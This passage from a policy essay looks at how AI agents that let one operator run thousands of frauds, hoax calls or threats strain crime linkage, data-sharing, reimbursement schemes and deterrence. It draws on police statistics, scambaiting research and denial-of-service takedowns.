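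Real crime counts vary more than a Poisson distribution predicts, partly because one burglary can lead to another. If the variance is twice the average, the 4.5 in the first row falls to 3.2 and the 7.1 in the last row falls to 5. A shared phrase may also mean only that several offenders copied the same script. The table includes only recorded offences, so if one victim in four reports the crime, the offender commits 40 offences for every ten in the table.

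### How much did police rely on maps?

Most street crime will still cluster, because robbers and burglars have to be where their victims are. Hot-spot patrols can deter a robber even if police don't know who he is or whether he works for a gang. If AI agents barely change burglary, as the earlier forecast suggests, patrolling the worst streets should work about as well as before.

Maps, on the other hand, have never helped police catch online fraudsters. A map can show where the victim lives, but the fraudster may be in a guarded compound on another continent. Maps may still become less important as remote crime grows. In a city with 10,000 street crimes and 5,000 remote ones, tripling the remote crimes would cut the share that maps can help with from 67% to 40%, even if the maps stayed just as accurate.

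Police lose the most when an offence no longer requires somebody nearby. Someone who wanted to frighten every witness in a trial once had to visit them or send people who could. Neighbours might have recognised a visitor, and police might have traced his route back to an address. If an operator has AI agents send the threats, police can't infer his address from the witnesses' addresses.

Remote crimes may be just as concentrated as street crimes, but in a few phone companies, marketplaces or banks instead of a few streets. Weisburd compares crime concentration with patterns in other fields, such as the 80/20 rule in economics, under which a small share of causes accounts for most of the results. Police do not patrol those companies, though, and may need a legal order to see their records.

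### Cases too small for any one police force

One police force receives all the reports when an offender commits ten burglaries in the same town, but if he commits ten frauds in ten towns, ten forces may receive one report each. The same splitting of reports among forces helped the hoax caller whose calls from one phone number reached 19 states.

Police and prosecutors have more cases than they can handle, so many set a minimum loss, formally or by habit, below which they won't pursue a fraud. Suppose an investigation costs $10,000 and each victim has lost $2,000. A force with one victim has a good reason to drop the case. Ten victims have lost $20,000 between them, enough to justify one investigation. But if they live in ten different places, any force that investigated would pay the whole cost while nine-tenths of the benefit went to people elsewhere, so every force can sensibly decline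 and the case may go uninvestigated.

Cheap agents make it more profitable for an offender to take small sums from each victim, so more cases fall below the threshold. The hypothetical operator who takes $70 from each of 100 people a day would collect about $2.6 million a year from 36,500 victims. If every police force required a loss of $5,000, none of those victims would qualify.

The law can sometimes treat scattered losses as one larger loss. The main American computer-crime statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes some offences more serious once losses reach $5,000 in a year, and federal prosecutors can include losses from a related course of conduct in that total. But they can add up the losses only once somebody has worked out that the cases are related. That may require records from a bank or phone company, which police often cannot get without first opening an investigation.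 If the records lead abroad, the force also needs help from another country, which it is unlikely to request for a $2,000 loss.

A national reporting centre solves part of the problem by collecting reports in one place. The FBI's complaint centre received about a million complaints in 2025. But collecting complaints is not the same as investigating them, and ten related complaints are hard to notice among a million. Many reports may never reach a national body, as the APCO survey suggested for swatting. A threshold based on the offender's total takings instead of each victim's loss would be fairer to people who lose small sums, but police would have to link the cases first.

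## How can scattered crimes be linked and stopped?

Crime linkage means working out that the same offender committed separate offences. Detectives have usually done it by comparing behaviour, such as how a burglar got in or what a robber said to the cashier. This works only if an offender behaves consistently from one crime to the next and differently from other offenders. A burglar may always force the back window, but if most burglars in town do the same, that habit won't show which burglaries were his.

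In 2019, the psychologist Jessica Woodhams and colleagues tested whether similar behaviour can link crimes by the same offender, using 3,364 sexual crimes from five countries. They scored every pair of crimes on how much behaviour the two shared. A pair by the same offender scored higher than a pair by different offenders 86% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For series that police had linked by DNA but not solved, the figure was 79%. Tests on solved crimes may therefore make linkage look easier than it is, since police may have solved some of those crimes because they were alike.

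Even a good test for linking crimes by behaviour produces mostly false matches when there are many crimes to compare. A set of 1,000 crimes contains 499,500 pairs. If one offender committed ten of the crimes and everyone else committed one each, only 45 pairs share an offender. A test that correctly matches 80% of those pairs and wrongly matches 5% of the others would produce 36 true matches and about 25,000 false ones. Behaviour can suggest which cases to look at together, but police need stronger evidence to prove the link.

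Craig Bennell and David Canter found in 2002 that the distance between two commercial burglaries was a better guide to whether the same person had committed both than the method of entry or the items stolen. Distance doesn't offer the same clue when an offender works by phone or message.

### Do AI agents make an offender easier to recognise?

Agents probably make an operator's crimes more consistent, because fifty agents with the same model and instructions tend to make the same choices. But they may also make his crimes harder to tell apart from other offenders', because thousands of others can use the same model. Suppose a phrase appears in 90% of his frauds and 30% of other offenders'. It is only three times as common in his, so it is weak evidence that a fraud is his. A bank account that appears in only 10% of his frauds but in one in 100,000 of theirs is 10,000 times as common in his,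 so it is much stronger evidence.

Agents can also change an offender's methods quickly. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes suspected Russian state hackers whose agents checked whether security products had recognised their malware and, if so, rebuilt it until it was no longer recognised. Anthropic also warns that an attack's sophistication no longer reliably shows who is behind it, since a lone activist can now run a campaign that used to need a skilled team.

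Some habits can still link crimes. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates in the same report each had their own tools and ways of working, but Anthropic judged from their approaches and objectives that they belonged to one operation. Outsiders can't easily check that kind of judgement. One affiliate also left the address of his own server exposed inside a victim's systems, which investigators can follow up.

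### Linking by accounts, phone numbers and servers

Software can reword a message for almost nothing, but bank accounts, phone numbers and servers take time and money to replace. Suppose three fraud victims paid into the same account, and one of them had received a call from a number that appears in 40 other reports. The bank can connect three cases and the phone company 41, but if they combine their records they can connect all 43.

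The rarer a trace is, the more reliably it links crimes. Everyone in a hotel may share one internet address, and thousands of lawful businesses may rent space from the same hosting company. An analyst who treats such common traces as links will merge unrelated crimes and bring innocent people under suspicion.

| What operations may share | Who holds the records | What that company can do | Main gap |
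|---|---|---|---|
| An account that receives money | Bank or payment company | Freeze it or delay payments to it | The operator finds another money mule |
| A phone number or SIM card | Phone company | Disconnect it | Profiles already registered with the number may keep working |
| A website or server | Hosting company | Take it offline | The company may be abroad and uncooperative |
| A profile | Marketplace or social network | Close it | A new profile may be cheap |
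| An account with an AI model | AI developer | Ban it | Open-weight models and stolen access keys |
| An employer's account | Job platform | Remove all its tasks | Each task can look harmless |

Tracing seized SIM cards and sharing their numbers partly solves the SIM card problem. The National Crime Agency's *NECC Annual Report 2025-2026*, which covers Britain's National Economic Crime Centre, describes a box of British SIM cards that authorities seized on the Thai border, apparently on its way to scam compounds. Investigators matched the cards' serial numbers with British suppliers. Phone companies then shared the blocked phone numbers with banks and technology companies, which can use them to find profiles that fraudsters registered with them.

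Victims' reports can help link crimes when combined with information from companies. Microsoft gave the agency information about people posing as its employees, and investigators compared it with more than 100 reports from British victims and with the FBI's information. Indian authorities arrested two key suspects at a call centre after 18 months, which is a long time when an operator can replace an account in a day.

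Eight large British banks also combine data with the police in a project called Data Fusion. Since July 2025 it has sent more than 100 pieces of financial intelligence to investigators and more than 50 to banks, according to the National Crime Agency. These figures don't measure how many crimes the leads prevented.

### What happens to a report of fraud?

In Britain, the City of London Police run the national fraud reporting service, Report Fraud, which replaced Action Fraud in December 2025. Staff review the reports and group related offences into packages for local forces. A package can contain one offence or hundreds. The same offence can go into several packages if it seems to involve more than one criminal network.

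The latest complete figures predate Report Fraud. They come from the Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2024 to 2025* (2025) and include frauds that two industry bodies recorded.

| Fraud offences | Year to March 2024 | Year to March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 1,214,639 | 1,225,778 |
| Passed to police forces | 24,870 | 50,715 |
| – to London's Metropolitan Police | 4,834 | 27,832 |
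| – to all other forces | 20,036 | 22,883 |
| Closed with a charge or summons | 3,699 | 5,530 |

About 4% of recorded frauds reached a police force in the second year, and there was one charge or summons for every 222 recorded. Many of the charges concern earlier years, so this ratio isn't the chance that a particular report leads to a charge. The total of 5,530 charges and summonses will also probably rise, because the Metropolitan Police's data were incomplete.

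Referrals doubled, but the Metropolitan Police received 89% of the increase, and the Home Office mentions one very large case sent to that force. Referrals to all other forces rose by 14%. The total can jump when analysts link thousands of offences in a single case. That is the purpose of linkage, but it makes the total a poor measure of how many separate investigations police have opened.

Finding a suspect is often not enough. Police closed 13,026 frauds for lack of evidence even though they had a suspect and the victim supported action, compared with 12,552 closed because they had identified no one. Linking cases better could help with both problems, because ten victims who describe the same account give a prosecutor more evidence than one.

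There are no comparable figures for the year to March 2026. The Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2025 to 2026* (2026) leaves out fraud because the police were still moving to the new system.

The City of London Police have published a first annual assessment of Report Fraud. In the first half of 2026, the average time to review a report, decide whether to pass it on and update the victim fell from 37 days to five, which gives banks a better chance of finding stolen money. The police also say that more than 180,000 victims received an "outcome", but this can be just an explanation of why the case was closed, with some advice on prevention.

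The assessment also counts reports in which victims mentioned AI. These rose from 193 in 2024–25 to 956 in 2025–26, and the losses rose from £1.2 million to £9.6 million. Like the FBI's figures on AI-related fraud, these depend on what victims noticed. The public made 299,046 fraud reports to Action Fraud in 2024–25. If that total has stayed about the same, only about 0.3% of reports now mention AI.

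The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center does similar work in the United States. It passes its complaints, about a million in 2025, to FBI field offices and other agencies, which decide whether to investigate. The FBI reports losses in detail but doesn't seem to publish how many complaints lead to a charge, so the two countries are hard to compare.

The centre's best-measured success is in recovering money. In 2024, its recovery team asked banks to stop payments in 3,020 cases involving $848 million, and the banks froze $562 million (66%), according to the FBI's report for that year. But those cases were fewer than 1% of the year's complaints. The team can act only when money may still be within reach, so banks would probably have frozen a smaller share of the money in the other cases.

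India also combines reporting with rapid blocking. According to government figures in The Free Press Journal's *Over 24 Lakh Cyber Complaints, ₹22,495 Crore Fraud Reported In 2025*, a system that began in 2021 had saved more than 81.9 billion rupees by the end of 2025 and led the authorities to block over 1.2 million SIM cards. The savings over about five years equal 36% of the fraud that Indians reported in 2025 alone.

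The UK government wants to block more fraud before anyone reports it. Its *New disruption unit launched in crackdown on fraud* announced an Online Crime Centre, with over £30 million in funding, where police, banks, and phone and technology companies share data. The centre was due to start work in April 2026. More than two-thirds of the scams originate abroad, so closing accounts may often be more realistic than arresting the people who use them.

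### Where can many operations be stopped at once?

An AI developer can stop every agent on an account by banning the account, however many victims the agents are talking to. Anthropic banned the 832 accounts in its study of malicious cyber activity, but the number of bans doesn't show how many offenders gave up. In another Anthropic case, an attacker used an organisation's stolen access key for about three weeks to attack others. To stop such an attacker, the developer has to cut off the victim's key. A developer can't ban an offender who runs an open-weight model on their own computer, because there is no account.

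Phone companies can check whether a caller is entitled to the number he displays. Since 2021, large American phone companies have had to attach a digital signature to calls on their internet-based networks, which makes false numbers easier to recognise. The signature does not show whether the caller is honest. The man who made hoax calls to 125 places used a number that a phone company had given him, so his calls would probably have passed the check. Older networks also cannot carry the signature.

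Phone companies block calls and texts on a larger scale. VodafoneThree told the UK government that it blocks about 1.7 million fraudulent calls a day and blocked over 139 million fraudulent texts in 2025. Software can redial immediately after a call is blocked, so a rising total may mean that the defence is improving or only that fraudsters are calling more.

Banks control the accounts that receive the money, and access to these accounts limits many frauds. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment for up to four working days if they have reason to suspect fraud. A delay gives the victim time to talk to someone other than the fraudster. It helps less in a long romance fraud, where the victim may insist on paying. Delays also inconvenience honest customers, and there is little public evidence on how much money they save.

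Reimbursement data are much better. British banks must now repay most victims who were tricked into sending money, up to a limit, and the sending and receiving banks split the cost equally. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) says victims recovered 88% of eligible losses in the rules' first year. In the United States, the three largest banks behind the payment service Zelle reimbursed victims of such scams only 12% of the time in 2023, according to a Senate investigation cited in *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting*.

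The eligible losses are only part of the total. UK Finance (2026), which represents the banks, calculates that banks repaid £354.3 million in 2025, or 61% of all losses from frauds in which the victim made the payment. Its figures cover more kinds of payment and account than the rules do.

Repaying a victim doesn't reduce the fraudster's profit. The reimbursement rules can still reduce fraud, because they make a receiving bank pay part of the losses that pass through its mule accounts. If ten victims each send £1,000 to one account, that bank may owe £5,000. Before the rules, it had less reason to act against such accounts, since the victims were usually other banks' customers.

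UK Finance, the banking trade body, wants technology companies to do more to stop fraud. By its count, 66% of cases and 32% of losses start online, while 17% of cases and 28% of losses start on telephone networks. Banks have an interest in shifting some of the cost to other companies, but the figures support their argument that a bank often sees the fraud only at the last step.

Screening by job platforms is the least tested of these defences. A platform could look for an employer who posts many related errands in different towns, or who asks workers to receive money. But as Krook's scenarios suggest, each errand may look innocent, and an employer can spread them over several platforms. Recruiters for violence and sabotage have mostly used messaging apps, social media and gaming sites, which don't check job offers.

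### Can AI agents turn the tables on scammers?

Scambaiting means posing as a victim to waste a scammer's time or learn about his operation. AI agents can now do this in thousands of conversations at once, and the British government plans to support police use of such chatbots.

A test on real scammers suggests that agents can collect useful evidence. *Send to which account?* (2025) reports that 466 of 2,638 attempts to engage scammers (18%) led the scammer to name a mule account. Among scammers who replied at least once, the share was 32%. Getting an account took ten messages on average, though one conversation took 60.

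*The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* models a scammer who also uses AI and suspects that some targets are decoys. After each message, he revises his estimate of the chance that the target is genuine, then chooses whether to go on, test the target or leave. He may lose a paying victim if he leaves too early, or give a decoy the details of a mule account if he stays too long.

In the simulations, scamming became unprofitable when decoys made up about 58% of targets. Defenders would need about 14 believable decoys for every ten genuine targets. Decoys collected the most account details at a lower share, about 45%. Above that, the scammer became so suspicious that he abandoned most conversations before naming an account.

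Far fewer decoys may be enough if the aim is to find accounts. The hypothetical fraudster with 10,000 conversations a day needs ten new receiving accounts daily. If 1% of his targets are decoys and 18% of those get him to disclose an account, defenders receive 18 disclosures a day, nearly two for each account he uses. This assumes he is as careless as the scammers in the field test, and the disclosures help only if the bank acts the same day.

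Cheaper conversation makes it harder to ruin a scammer by wasting his time, but it could help defenders find accounts. In the model, cutting the scammer's cost per message to an eighth made him more patient, and the share of decoy conversations that revealed an account rose from 22% to 32%.

Scammers would probably respond by screening targets better. In the model, when scammers got even modestly better at recognising decoys, the success rate of decoys that pushed them to discuss payment fell from 23% to 10%. Decoys that waited for the scammer to mention payment succeeded less often at first, but their success rate fell little as scammers improved. Scammers can also wait longer before naming an account, though that gives genuine victims more time to back out.

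The modellers conclude that defenders win the arms race if both sides improve at the same pace. Their evidence is weak, because the decoys' mimicry is ahead of the scammer's detection at every step of the path they call "equal-pace". For example, they compare mimicry at 0.5 with detection at 0.25, on scales from zero to one. The model also gives the scammer 50 mule accounts that he can never replace, whereas a real operator would recruit more. As a result, every simulated campaign ended when he ran out of accounts.

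### The case against pooling data

Linking crimes across a country means searching the records of people who have done nothing wrong. Suppose banks check 50 million accounts, of which 50,000 belong to money mules. A system that recognises 90% of the mules and wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else would flag 45,000 mules and about 250,000 innocent people. If the banks froze every flagged account, about five in six of the frozen accounts would belong to innocent people, some of whom would be unable to pay their rent.

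Even a correct match can harm someone who deserves help. A mule may be a romance-fraud victim or a child threatened by a gang. The Children's Society, a charity, warned in a statement published by the UK government that such young people often face prosecution and "financial blacklisting". If banks share their suspicions, a young person may be unable to open an account at any bank.

Some of the data are also sensitive. Phone companies' location records, for example, could show who had attended a protest or visited a clinic. British investigators used such records and customers' fraud reports to find people who sent scam texts in bulk, according to the National Crime Agency. That operation led to four arrests and recovered more than a million stolen card details.

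Powers created for one purpose tend to be used for others. In 2008 the council in Poole, an English coastal town, used a surveillance law best known as a tool against terrorism and serious crime to follow a family for three weeks. The council wanted to check whether they lived in a school's catchment area. A tribunal did not rule the surveillance unlawful until 2010.

Supporters of pooling can reply that banks and phone companies already hold these records and block customers on suspicion. A bank on its own may see only that a customer passes on money from strangers. If it could also see that she had spent months talking to a known scam profile, it might recognise her as a victim.

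The objection applies more strongly to monitoring conversations than to sharing lists of blocked accounts. A list of SIM cards that a phone company has already disconnected reveals little about anyone else, while scanning private messages requires reading everyone's. Scanning may also not work, since the moderation tools that Gressel and colleagues tested missed all 250 simulated romance-baiting conversations. AI developers fall between these two cases because they can look for accounts that run hundreds of conversations at once before reading any of them, and so leave most users' conversations unread.

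Several safeguards would reduce the harm while still allowing crimes to be linked. Companies can use encryption to compare lists so that each learns only which entries match. A match can justify briefly delaying a payment, but a person should review the evidence before the bank closes an account. Customers need a quick way to appeal, and the law can limit what the data are used for and how long anyone keeps them. An independent body should publish how often the system is wrong. The National Crime Agency's report counts arrests, seized money and suspicious accounts, but not the innocent customers whose accounts banks froze.

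## Does the threat of punishment still work against one offender with thousands of operations?

Freezing accounts and disconnecting phones can stop crimes in progress. Punishment is also supposed to discourage people from starting. The standard theory of deterrence comes from the economist Gary Becker, who argued in *Crime and Punishment* (1968) that a theory of crime can extend the economist's usual analysis of choice, with no special account of criminals' psychology or inherited traits.

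In its simplest form, the theory predicts that a person will not commit a crime if p × f exceeds Y, where p is the chance of punishment, f is the punishment's cost to him in dollars, and Y is his gain. If a fraud brings in $70 and one fraud in 1,000 leads to punishment, the punishment has to cost him more than $70,000 to deter him. Becker's full version, pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y), also covers people who dislike or enjoy risk, because it uses the offender's utility U, the value he puts on an amount of money.

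Most of the evidence suggests that longer sentences would not make up for employing fewer detectives. In the simple model of deterrence they would, and the government would save money, because a 10% chance of a $1,000 fine deters exactly as much as a 1% chance of a $10,000 fine.

### Is it the arrest or the sentence that deters?

The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed the research in 2013. According to the National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), his main finding was that the certainty of being caught deters far more than the punishment does. In *Deterrence*, Nagin discusses five studies of the threat of prison that he finds convincing. In one, a randomised trial, the threat of a short jail term made many people pay overdue fines. In another, Californians who faced at least 25 years for a third serious offence had about 20% fewer arrests than similar people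 who did not, though the cost of those sentences probably far exceeded the benefit.

The other three studies found no effect. One looked at longer sentences for gun crime in Richmond, Virginia, and two at the harsher penalties that young people face once they are old enough for adult courts. In one of the two studies of young people, young men knew that their risk of jail had risen but did not clearly offend less. Nagin concludes that a short sentence deters more than no sentence, but that adding years to a long one deters little further crime. One reason may be that people who are arrested lose the respect of family and employers whatever the sentence.

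Cambridge University Press' *Getting Deterrence Right* (2025) disputes this, objecting that most research overlooks how certainty, severity and speed interact. That criticism is fair, and Nagin himself notes that even certain punishment deters only if it is unpleasant. City Journal's *Why Incarceration Matters* defends long sentences, citing official American studies that link them to less reoffending. But those studies are about people who have already been to prison, not people deciding whether to commit a crime. Nagin's review of that research also found that prison either has no effect on reoffending or slightly increases it.

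The interaction between certainty, severity and speed matters a great deal for an operator with thousands of operations.

### More operations, a likelier arrest and a smaller penalty for each

Suppose each operation has a 0.1% chance, p, of leaving a trace that leads police to the operator, and one trace is enough. The chance that they catch him after N operations is 1 − (1 − p)^N, the same formula as for the exposure of a criminal group. Stigler (1974) used this formula in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* and pointed out that the chance approaches certainty as N grows.

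Now suppose the sentence is four years no matter how many operations he has run. He gains $70 from each operation and would pay $50,000 to avoid a year in prison, so he would pay $200,000 to avoid the full sentence.

| Operations | Chance of capture | Expected sentence per operation | Total gain | Expected cost of punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1.5 days | $70 | $200 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.4 days | $7,000 | $19,000 |
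| 1,000 | 63% | 0.9 days | $70,000 | $126,000 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 0.15 days | $700,000 | $200,000 |

By Becker's reasoning, this operator would lose by committing one fraud or even 1,000, but above about 2,700 frauds the gain exceeds the expected punishment. Committing 10,000 is worthwhile even though a prison sentence is nearly certain. A law that deters small offenders can therefore fail to deter large ones.

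The table assumes that police arrest the offender only after he has finished. If they arrested him at the first trace, he would complete 1,000 operations on average, gain $70,000 and lose $200,000, so he would do better not to start. But agents that run 10,000 operations a day would produce the first trace in under two and a half hours on average, and an investigation can take months. Raising the chance of a trace from 0.1% to 1% per operation hardly changes the chance of catching someone who runs 10,000 operations, which is already close to 100%. It moves the first trace from the 1,000th operation to the 100th on average, but that helps only if police act on it quickly.

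Delay also weakens the threat for people who think little about the future. Kleiman (2005), in *When Brute Force Fails*, argues that random, delayed, severe punishment would work on perfectly rational offenders but works poorly on the many who are reckless, impulsive or badly informed. If each hoax call has a 0.1% chance of leaving a useful trace, a teenager has a 61% chance of making 500 calls without leaving one, and he may well conclude that nobody is looking for him.

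The formula also assumes that the operations are independent, which is doubtful when agents share software and accounts. Suppose one operator in 1,000 makes a mistake at the start that exposes everything he does, and the others make none. An operator's chance of capture is then 0.1% whether he runs one operation or 10,000. The formula can also err by understating the risk of capture. Stigler thought that the chance of detection rises after each arrest, because the police learn an offender's habits.

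If one trace is not enough to catch an offender, the chance of catching them depends on whether police link the crimes. For someone who runs 1,000 operations, that chance falls from 63% when one trace is enough to 26% when police need two and always compare them. If police never compare traces, the chance is zero however many operations the offender runs. Linking also affects the sentence, because a prosecutor who knows of only one hoax call can't charge the caller with the other 999.

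Replacing accomplices with software removes most of the punishment that offenders together used to risk for a crime. If police catch fifty callers and their organiser, and each gets four years, their sentences total 204 years. The organiser serves only four of those years, but the callers' risk of prison also cost him money, because they wanted higher wages for taking it. An operator who uses fifty agents instead risks only his own four years.

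### What discourages one more crime?

Economists use the term marginal deterrence for the extra penalty that discourages someone from committing a worse crime, or another one. Stigler observed that if a thief loses a hand for taking $5, he may as well take $5,000. If the penalty for both a minor assault and a murder is death, someone who has committed the assault faces no extra penalty for murder.

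A fixed maximum sentence has a similar effect on someone who commits the same crime repeatedly. In the example above, the first operation adds a day and a half to the expected sentence. After 1,000 operations, the next one adds about 13 hours, and after 10,000 it adds six seconds.

Alan Filion's sentence for swatting came to about four days per call. If he had made ten times as many calls and received the same sentence, it would have been less than ten hours per call. A more extreme case is the British teenager who ran Titaniumstresser, a website that sold denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a website or a home internet connection with traffic. *Booting the Booters*, by Collier, Thomas and colleagues, says customers reportedly used it for 1.7 million attacks. An appeal left him with a sentence of 21 months, which works out at 32 seconds per attack.

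Real sentences aren't fixed at four years, as they are in the table, because courts can take the number of victims into account. But courts can't lengthen sentences indefinitely. To keep the expected sentence at a day and a half per operation, a court would have to impose 40 years on someone who ran 10,000 operations. If Nagin is right about long sentences, most of those years would deter nobody.

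Financial penalties work better at this scale because they can keep rising with the number of victims. If capture is almost certain, a penalty of slightly more than $70 per fraud is enough to make the whole scheme unprofitable. But the money is hard to find. A court ordered the owner of Titaniumstresser to repay £69,629, about 4 pence per attack, or face two more years in prison.

Stigler thought that the risk of capture gave criminals a strong incentive to make a few attempts at very large sums. Cheap agents make the opposite strategy more attractive, because police seldom pursue very small losses. If the chance that police trace a $70 fraud is one in 100,000 instead of one in 1,000, an operator can commit 1,000 of them with only a 1% chance of capture. He would probably run a far greater risk by stealing $70,000 from one person. Stigler expected the state to pursue an offender harder for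 repeated crimes as well as for large ones, but police can do so only if they know that the same person committed them.

### When there are more crimes than the police can handle

Police have limited time, so more crime means less attention to each case and a lower risk per operation, which we have treated as constant so far. Kleiman calls the result enforcement swamping. A high crime rate lowers the risk of punishment, which keeps the crime rate high.

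In 2009 Kleiman and Beau Kilmer published a mathematical model of this process. Kleiman explained it in *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2009) using two people, Al and Bob. Obeying a rule costs each of them $10 and the penalty for breaking it is $15, but the authorities can punish only one person per round. If only Al breaks the rule, he is certain to pay $15, so he would rather obey. If both break it, each has an even chance of being punished and expects to pay $7.50 on average, so both would rather break it. Al chooses first and knows that Bob will follow his example, so they both break the rule.

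The authorities can change this without any more capacity by announcing that if both men break the rule, they will punish Al. Al then obeys, which leaves Bob certain to be punished if he breaks the rule, so he obeys too and the authorities punish nobody. According to the abstract in Computational Legal Studies' *The Dynamics of Deterrence* (2009), Kleiman and Kilmer also found in simulations that concentrated penalties can reduce crime with less punishment than random ones, especially after a warning. Kulick, Prieger and Kleiman conclude in *Targeted Enforcement against Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products* (2016) that enforcement achieves more before an illegal market has grown than afterwards.

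One operator could start this process for everyone else. Suppose police can solve 100 frauds a year, and many more people would commit fraud if the risk of punishment fell below 5%. With 1,000 frauds a year, the risk is 10%. If an operator adds 3,000, the risk falls to 2.5%, and more people start committing fraud. But if police recognise that one operator is behind all 3,000, they have only one extra investigation, and the risk to everyone else hardly changes.

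Police could try Kleiman's solution by announcing that they will always pursue the largest operator first. Nobody would then want to be the largest, which would restore some marginal deterrence. But operators can't see how large their rivals are, so none of them would know who would be pursued first. Kleiman's practical examples were a probation programme and a local crackdown on drug dealing. Unlike probation officers, who know whom they are threatening, police may not even know that a particular operator exists.

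### After the London riots

Kleiman compares offenders to prey animals that find safety in numbers, and says riots follow the same logic. In August 2011, between 13,000 and 15,000 people, some of them only spectators, were involved in riots in London and other English cities, with more than 5,000 crimes in five days. Bell, Jaitman and Machin (2014), in *Crime deterrence*, studied how crime in London changed after the courts imposed unusually harsh sentences in response.

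Jaitman and Machin (2014) report in *Does tougher sentencing deter crime?* that rioters who went to court were almost three times as likely to go straight to custody as similar people who had committed the same offences a year earlier. Their sentences were about two months longer than the earlier average of 13 months. Over the next six months, the kinds of crime that rioters had committed, such as burglary and criminal damage, became less common across London. In areas without riots, the overall crime rate fell by 3%. Other kinds of crime rose slightly.

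The fall in crime far from the riots is evidence of deterrence, because locking up rioters can't easily explain it. The study seems to conflict with Nagin's view that severity matters little. But the police had also begun making immediate arrests, the courts worked unusually fast, and newspapers reported the sentences widely. By September 2012, police had made 4,600 arrests, equal to about a third of the number of people involved. A potential burglar could have concluded both that the police were more likely to catch him and that judges had become harsher.

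Bell and colleagues also found signs that offenders switched to crimes for which sentences had not risen. An operator could switch more easily than a burglar, since he might only have to give his agents new instructions.

### What worked against paid denial-of-service attacks?

Denial-of-service attacks are a useful precedent because software has long let one person supply them in very large numbers. Websites known as booters sell them for about $10 to $20 a month, often to teenagers who want to disconnect an opponent in an online game. In 2019 Collier and colleagues compared how the number of attacks changed after arrests, sentences, website seizures and police advertisements. They used decoy machines, which attackers unknowingly used in their attacks, to count the attacks, and checked the counts against the running totals that booters publish.

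*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) studies two later waves of seizures. The table combines its results with those of Collier and colleagues.

| Action | Change in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| October 2016: a large hacking forum closes its booter section | −30% | 13 weeks |
| December 2017: sentencing of a man linked to the booter vDOS | −24% | 3 weeks |
| December 2017 to June 2018: British police advertise warnings | Growth stops in the UK | 7 to 8 months |
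| April 2018: police seize the booter Webstresser and make arrests | −21% | 3 weeks |
| October 2018: sentencing over the Mirai attack software, and other events | −40% | 8 weeks |
| December 2018: the FBI seizes 15 web addresses and arrests three operators | −32% | 10 weeks |
| December 2022: police seize 49 web addresses and make arrests | −20% to −40% | about 6 weeks |
| May 2023: police seize 13 more | No clear change | – |

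Closing many sites at once had longer-lasting effects than closing one. Sentences had no consistent effect, and several well-publicised ones are missing from the table because no clear drop in attacks followed them. The figures up to 2018 may overstate the effect of police actions, because Collier and colleagues first looked for unusual drops in attacks and then matched them to events in the news. Some matches could be coincidences, so they are cautious about cause and effect. Vu and colleagues add that attacks often decline around Christmas, so even the first wave of seizures may have achieved less than it seems.

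During an advertising campaign in Britain, people who searched Google for booters saw a warning that the attacks were illegal. Before the campaign, attacks on British targets had been growing at about 60% of the American rate. During it, British growth stopped while American growth sped up. The campaign cost only a few thousand pounds, according to Vu and colleagues. But the effect faded soon after it ended, and similar campaigns elsewhere in Europe had mixed results.

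Collier and colleagues doubt that any of this was deterrence in Becker's sense. They think many customers believed the attacks were harmless and more or less legal, and that the warnings corrected this belief before new customers got involved. If so, warnings should work best on beginners. An AI company could show a warning to a user whose requests begin to resemble mass harassment, but the warning probably wouldn't stop someone who already sells bomb threats for a living.

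Alongside the later seizures, Britain's National Crime Agency set up fake booters, which attracted about 7,000 visits in two months and told people who registered that the attacks were illegal. The agency wanted customers to wonder whether the next site they tried also belonged to the police. Vu and colleagues found more fear of arrest on a hacking forum than five years earlier. One operator wrote that his income had become risky and that more police action was coming. Yet the number of attacks recovered within about six weeks, so the fear apparently discouraged some people but did not reduce the crime for long.

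### Does one arrest end thousands of operations?

Prison can also reduce crime by incapacitation: an offender can't commit crimes against the public while he is locked up, however rational or irrational he is. A four-year sentence for a burglar who breaks into ten houses a year prevents 40 burglaries. The same sentence for an operator who runs 10,000 operations a year could prevent 40,000 operations. On these figures, one successful investigation of an operator could prevent as many crimes as 1,000 successful investigations of burglars, although each burglary probably does more harm than a small fraud or a nuisance call.

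The calculation assumes that nobody replaces him. Other fraudsters competing for the same victims would take some of the money he would have stolen. After the FBI's operation in December 2018, one surviving booter ended up with about 60% of the market as it recovered. In the first wave of seizures that Vu and colleagues studied, 25 of the 48 booters came back, half of them within a day, but they attracted 80% to 90% fewer visits than before.

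Software can also keep running without its owner. Vu and colleagues found that one customer's system went on sending attack requests to booters months after police had seized those services. Millions of computers remained infected with the malicious program Conficker for years after defenders had cut it off from its controllers. An imprisoned operator's agents could carry on until somebody closed their accounts or the credit ran out. A fraud would soon run out of working bank accounts, but hoax calls don't need them and could continue for longer. Police who arrest an operator therefore need to find his servers and accounts too, preferably on the same day.

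The threat of punishment can deter an offender without stopping others from copying his program, and it can even lead him to share it. In September 2016, the programmer who wrote Mirai, which hijacked household devices to launch denial-of-service attacks, published its code. Collier and colleagues say he apparently feared arrest and wanted an excuse for having a copy. Three weeks later, an attack using Mirai disrupted Twitter, Netflix and many other sites. Copies of the agent program in the FBI's November 2026 warning are also still circulating.

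### Operators whom police cannot reach

All of this assumes that police can arrest the operator once they know who he is. If he lives in a country that will not extradite him, his chance of punishment stays low however many traces he leaves. Suppose there is a 2% chance that he ever travels to a country that will hand him over. If the sentence is four years, his expected penalty for 10,000 operations is 29 days, or about four minutes per operation. Doubling the sentence would raise that to about eight minutes.

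There is weak evidence that offenders notice such differences. After the Webstresser arrests, attacks fell significantly in the United States and several European countries but not in Russia, which Collier and colleagues attribute to Russia's approach to extradition. However, they classified attacks by the victim's country, assuming that most attackers choose victims in their own country. They also estimate that attacks on Russian targets fell by 37% after the vDOS sentencing, which is hard to explain if Russian offenders felt safe from foreign courts. Police action can also provoke retaliation. Attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled after Dutch police led the Webstresser operation.

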